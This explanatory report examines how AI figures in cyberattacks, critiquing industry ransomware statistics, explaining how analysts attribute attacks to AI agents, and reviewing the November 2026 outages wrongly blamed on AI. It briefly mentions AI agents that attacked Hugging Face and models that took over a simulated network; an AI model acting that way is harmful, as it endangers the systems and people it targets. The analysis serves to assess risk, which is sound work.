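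OpenAI's explanation of the danger mentions attacks on military and industrial systems. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, referred to infrastructure more directly. One of its warning levels was a model that could enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks, such as those that disrupt critical national infrastructure. The September 2025 version is more general and covers models that give enough help with high-impact attacks to increase expected harm on a severe scale.

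A model can be dangerous to a hospital long before it reaches the Critical level in OpenAI's framework. The framework covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Past ransomware attacks caused an estimated 13 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. At that rate, 2,000 deaths would require about 154,000 patients in attacked hospitals, or roughly 1,000 hospitals with 150 patients each. Counting grave injuries would lower the number of hospitals, but an attack on one region would still fall far short of severe harm.

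These thresholds also depend on interpretation. The models that took over AISI's hardened simulated network came close to the Critical threshold as the 2025 framework words it, because they were given only an objective and a starting point. But nobody was defending the network, and the individual steps in the Hugging Face attack were mostly familiar. The company that wants to use or sell a model decides which of these facts matters more.

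### The claim that AI was behind 84% of ransomware attacks

Industry surveys produce the most quotable numbers. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) described a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries by the security company Semperis. All respondents worked for organisations that had suffered at least one successful attack, according to Clubic's *En France, 1 attaque par ransomware sur 5 aurait exploité les systèmes* (2026).

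The 84% appears to add together two groups in Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), the 40% of respondents who were victims of an "AI-based" attack and the 44% whose own AI agents or systems the attackers exploited. Only the first figure concerns attackers' use of AI. In the second group, an intruder may have misused a company's chatbot or agent along with its other software. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director who advises Semperis, told CBS News that such intruders probably get in through the same weakness as before.

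Adding the 40% and 44% shares is correct only if no victim belongs to both groups. The survey may have allowed only one answer per respondent, which would rule out overlap. If it allowed more than one and the two answers were independent, the combined share would be 1 − 0.60 × 0.56, or about 66%. If the groups overlapped as much as possible, it would be 44%.

Semperis also switches between counting victims and counting attacks. It reports the two parts mostly as shares of victims, but the total as a share of attacks. These measures can differ because 69% of respondents had suffered more than one attack. An organisation attacked four times, once with AI, counts as an AI victim even though three of the attacks did not involve AI.

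The French results raise a more basic doubt about whether the survey answers are reliable. French respondents said attackers used AI in only 1% of cases and exploited the victim's AI in 20%. Criminals work across borders, so it is hard to see why they would use AI 40 times as often elsewhere. All the French organisations also said they had suffered several successful ransomware attacks in a year, and half said they had suffered several in a single week, which suggests that respondents defined a successful attack loosely. A victim normally sees a locked computer and some records of the intrusion, and has little way of knowing what software the attacker used to plan it.

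Semperis says it provides "AI-powered identity security", which protects the systems that control who can log in. Its report (Semperis, 2025) finds that 87% of attacks compromised those systems and that only half of the victims had dedicated backups for them. Both findings help sell the company's products. They may still be correct, but the company has little reason to check whether its most striking number is too high.

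Other companies have asked different questions and found very different numbers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026) reports that 65% of ransomware victims surveyed by the security company Proofpoint said AI had made the attack more effective, mainly through more convincing emails and impersonation. Nairametrics' *AI cyberattacks surge 56%, cost businesses $6.04 million per breach* (2026) reports IBM's finding that just over a quarter of organisations that suffered a malicious attack described it as AI-driven. Of those AI-driven attacks, 45% were deepfake impersonations and 19% involved AI-generated malware, which means such malware figured in about 5% of all the malicious attacks.

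Securin (2026), another security company, studied 7,061 confirmed victims of 117 ransomware groups in 2025. Most groups used AI for routine tasks such as translating messages and fixing code, and only a few campaigns depended on it. Securin also sells AI-based security, so its more modest finding does not obviously serve its interests. This is probably the best of these estimates for 2025, but it predates the agent attacks of 2026.

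*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) had earlier given a figure similar to the 84%, putting the AI-driven share of ransomware attacks at 80%. Two of its four authors worked at MIT and two at Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk. The researchers Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins ridiculed the paper for its lack of evidence, and MIT's business school withdrew it, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*.

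Even the total number of ransomware attacks is uncertain. The research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 attacks claimed by criminals in the third quarter of 2026, a record, with those on healthcare up 39% from the previous quarter. Victims had confirmed only 247 of the total, or about 9%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026). Gangs have reason to exaggerate and victims to keep quiet, so the true figure is probably between the two. The magazine offers AI as a possible explanation for the rise, but the count includes no data on the tools the gangs used.

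### How analysts decide that an AI ran an attack

Examining one attack closely is more reliable. The best evidence is the agent's instructions, which investigators have seen only when the attacker used a commercial model or left a server exposed. Otherwise they look for signs of an agent in what the intruder left behind, such as the quick corrections and explanatory comments in the JadePuffer attack.

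These signs can mislead. A criminal who copies code from a chatbot will leave the same helpful comments as an agent that works alone. An ordinary script can also act fast, so an intelligent response to an unexpected error is better evidence of an agent than speed is.

Agent attacks are also harder to identify because they are rare. Suppose agents run 50 of every 1,000 attacks, and a certain sign appears in 90% of those attacks and 10% of the rest. It will appear in 45 attacks by agents and 95 by people, so an analyst who sees it and blames an agent will be right only about a third of the time. If a second sign, equally reliable and independent of the first, also appeared, the analyst would be right about 80% of the time. But signs are rarely independent, since one AI-written program can produce several at once.

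Analysts can also miss agents that attackers did use. According to CBS News, Tomer Bar, who works in security research at Semperis, says in the company's report that attackers can test their code with language models, so they will make fewer encryption mistakes. Errors such as JadePuffer's lost key may become less common. Investigators mostly see careless attackers, which may make agents look rarer and less competent than they are.

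Claims of a "first" deserve particular care. Anthropic reported the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign in 2025, Sysdig the first agentic ransomware in July 2026, and Google the first fully automated attack in November. All three can be right, because each company described something slightly different, but each also gained publicity from being first.

A victim may know that an AI was involved in an attack without knowing who sent it. Hugging Face, for example, did not know at first that the agents attacking it were OpenAI's. Participants in RAND's exercises wanted to know who was responsible more than anything else. A hospital needs this information less urgently, since its staff switch to paper whoever the attacker is.

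### The outages of November 2026

A series of failures in November 2026 showed how readily people blame AI for an outage. On 12 November much of Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook email, stopped working around the world. The next day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded departures nationwide for almost five hours, and airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights. On 16 November JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble moving money. Apple, United Airlines and the National Security Agency also had problems. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) reports that Rohit Krishnan, an AI researcher, calculated that it was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013.

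The most prominent AI theory came from the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin. On 16 November he told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact thought programs that write and repair their own code might be overwhelming older systems. IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026) notes that he named no such program. In the same interview he said that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, considered the incidents unrelated and that he was 98% certain they were not cyberattacks, but he did not explain that figure. IBTimes UK also reported that the outages had drawn new attention to Amodei's forecast of an internet takeover.

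The companies and agencies gave more ordinary explanations. PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment* reports that Microsoft traced its outage to a bug introduced in July, which left more than 80% of its gateway servers unresponsive, and that JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. The FAA's trouble began when its contractor, L3Harris, replaced a router in Arkansas. The Straits Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* describes a flood of 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which disrupted radar and communications at 17 of the FAA's 22 main control centres. A flood like this looks much like a denial-of-service attack from the receiving end.

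On 1 December L3Harris said that two types of router were incompatible, and WPTV's *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026) reports that the routers flooded the network with messages. This explanation comes from the company that installed the equipment, and EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) cites an unnamed person who told The Washington Post that there was no final determination yet. The case against an attack is stronger than the case for the router explanation, because investigators can rule out a break-in before they know exactly which setting failed.

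Some suspicion of the official explanations was reasonable. Bri Frost of the security company Cloud Range told Sunnucks that the first public statement after a failure almost always rules out a cyberattack, usually before the investigation is finished. She said such statements may be right, but making them so early reduces trust. The timing of the outages is a much weaker reason for suspicion. Thirteen years contain almost 700 weeks, and one of them would be the worst even if the outages were unrelated. Findlay Whitelaw of the security company Exabeam told TechRadar that timing alone does not establish a common cause, and that many services depend on the same few platforms, so one fault can look like several.

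The Microsoft fault affected patients' care without any attacker. England's health service fell back on other computer systems or paper records, according to Arab News' *England's health service triggers contingency after Microsoft outage*. A union leader said that emergency call handlers could not pass on patients' details in the normal way, though life-threatening cases appeared to be unaffected. In the first hours of such an outage, hospital staff cannot easily tell a fault from an attack. If they assume an attack and unplug everything, they may lose the EHR as well as email.

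AI may still have contributed indirectly. HeadTopics reports that the number of bug fixes Microsoft makes each week has quadrupled in 2026, while AI has helped researchers find many more flaws. If each fix has the same small chance of breaking something, four times as many fixes would cause about four times as many failures. A hospital that tests each update for a week before installing it gives attackers a week to use the flaw it fixes, but installing it immediately risks a failure like the one caused by the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024.
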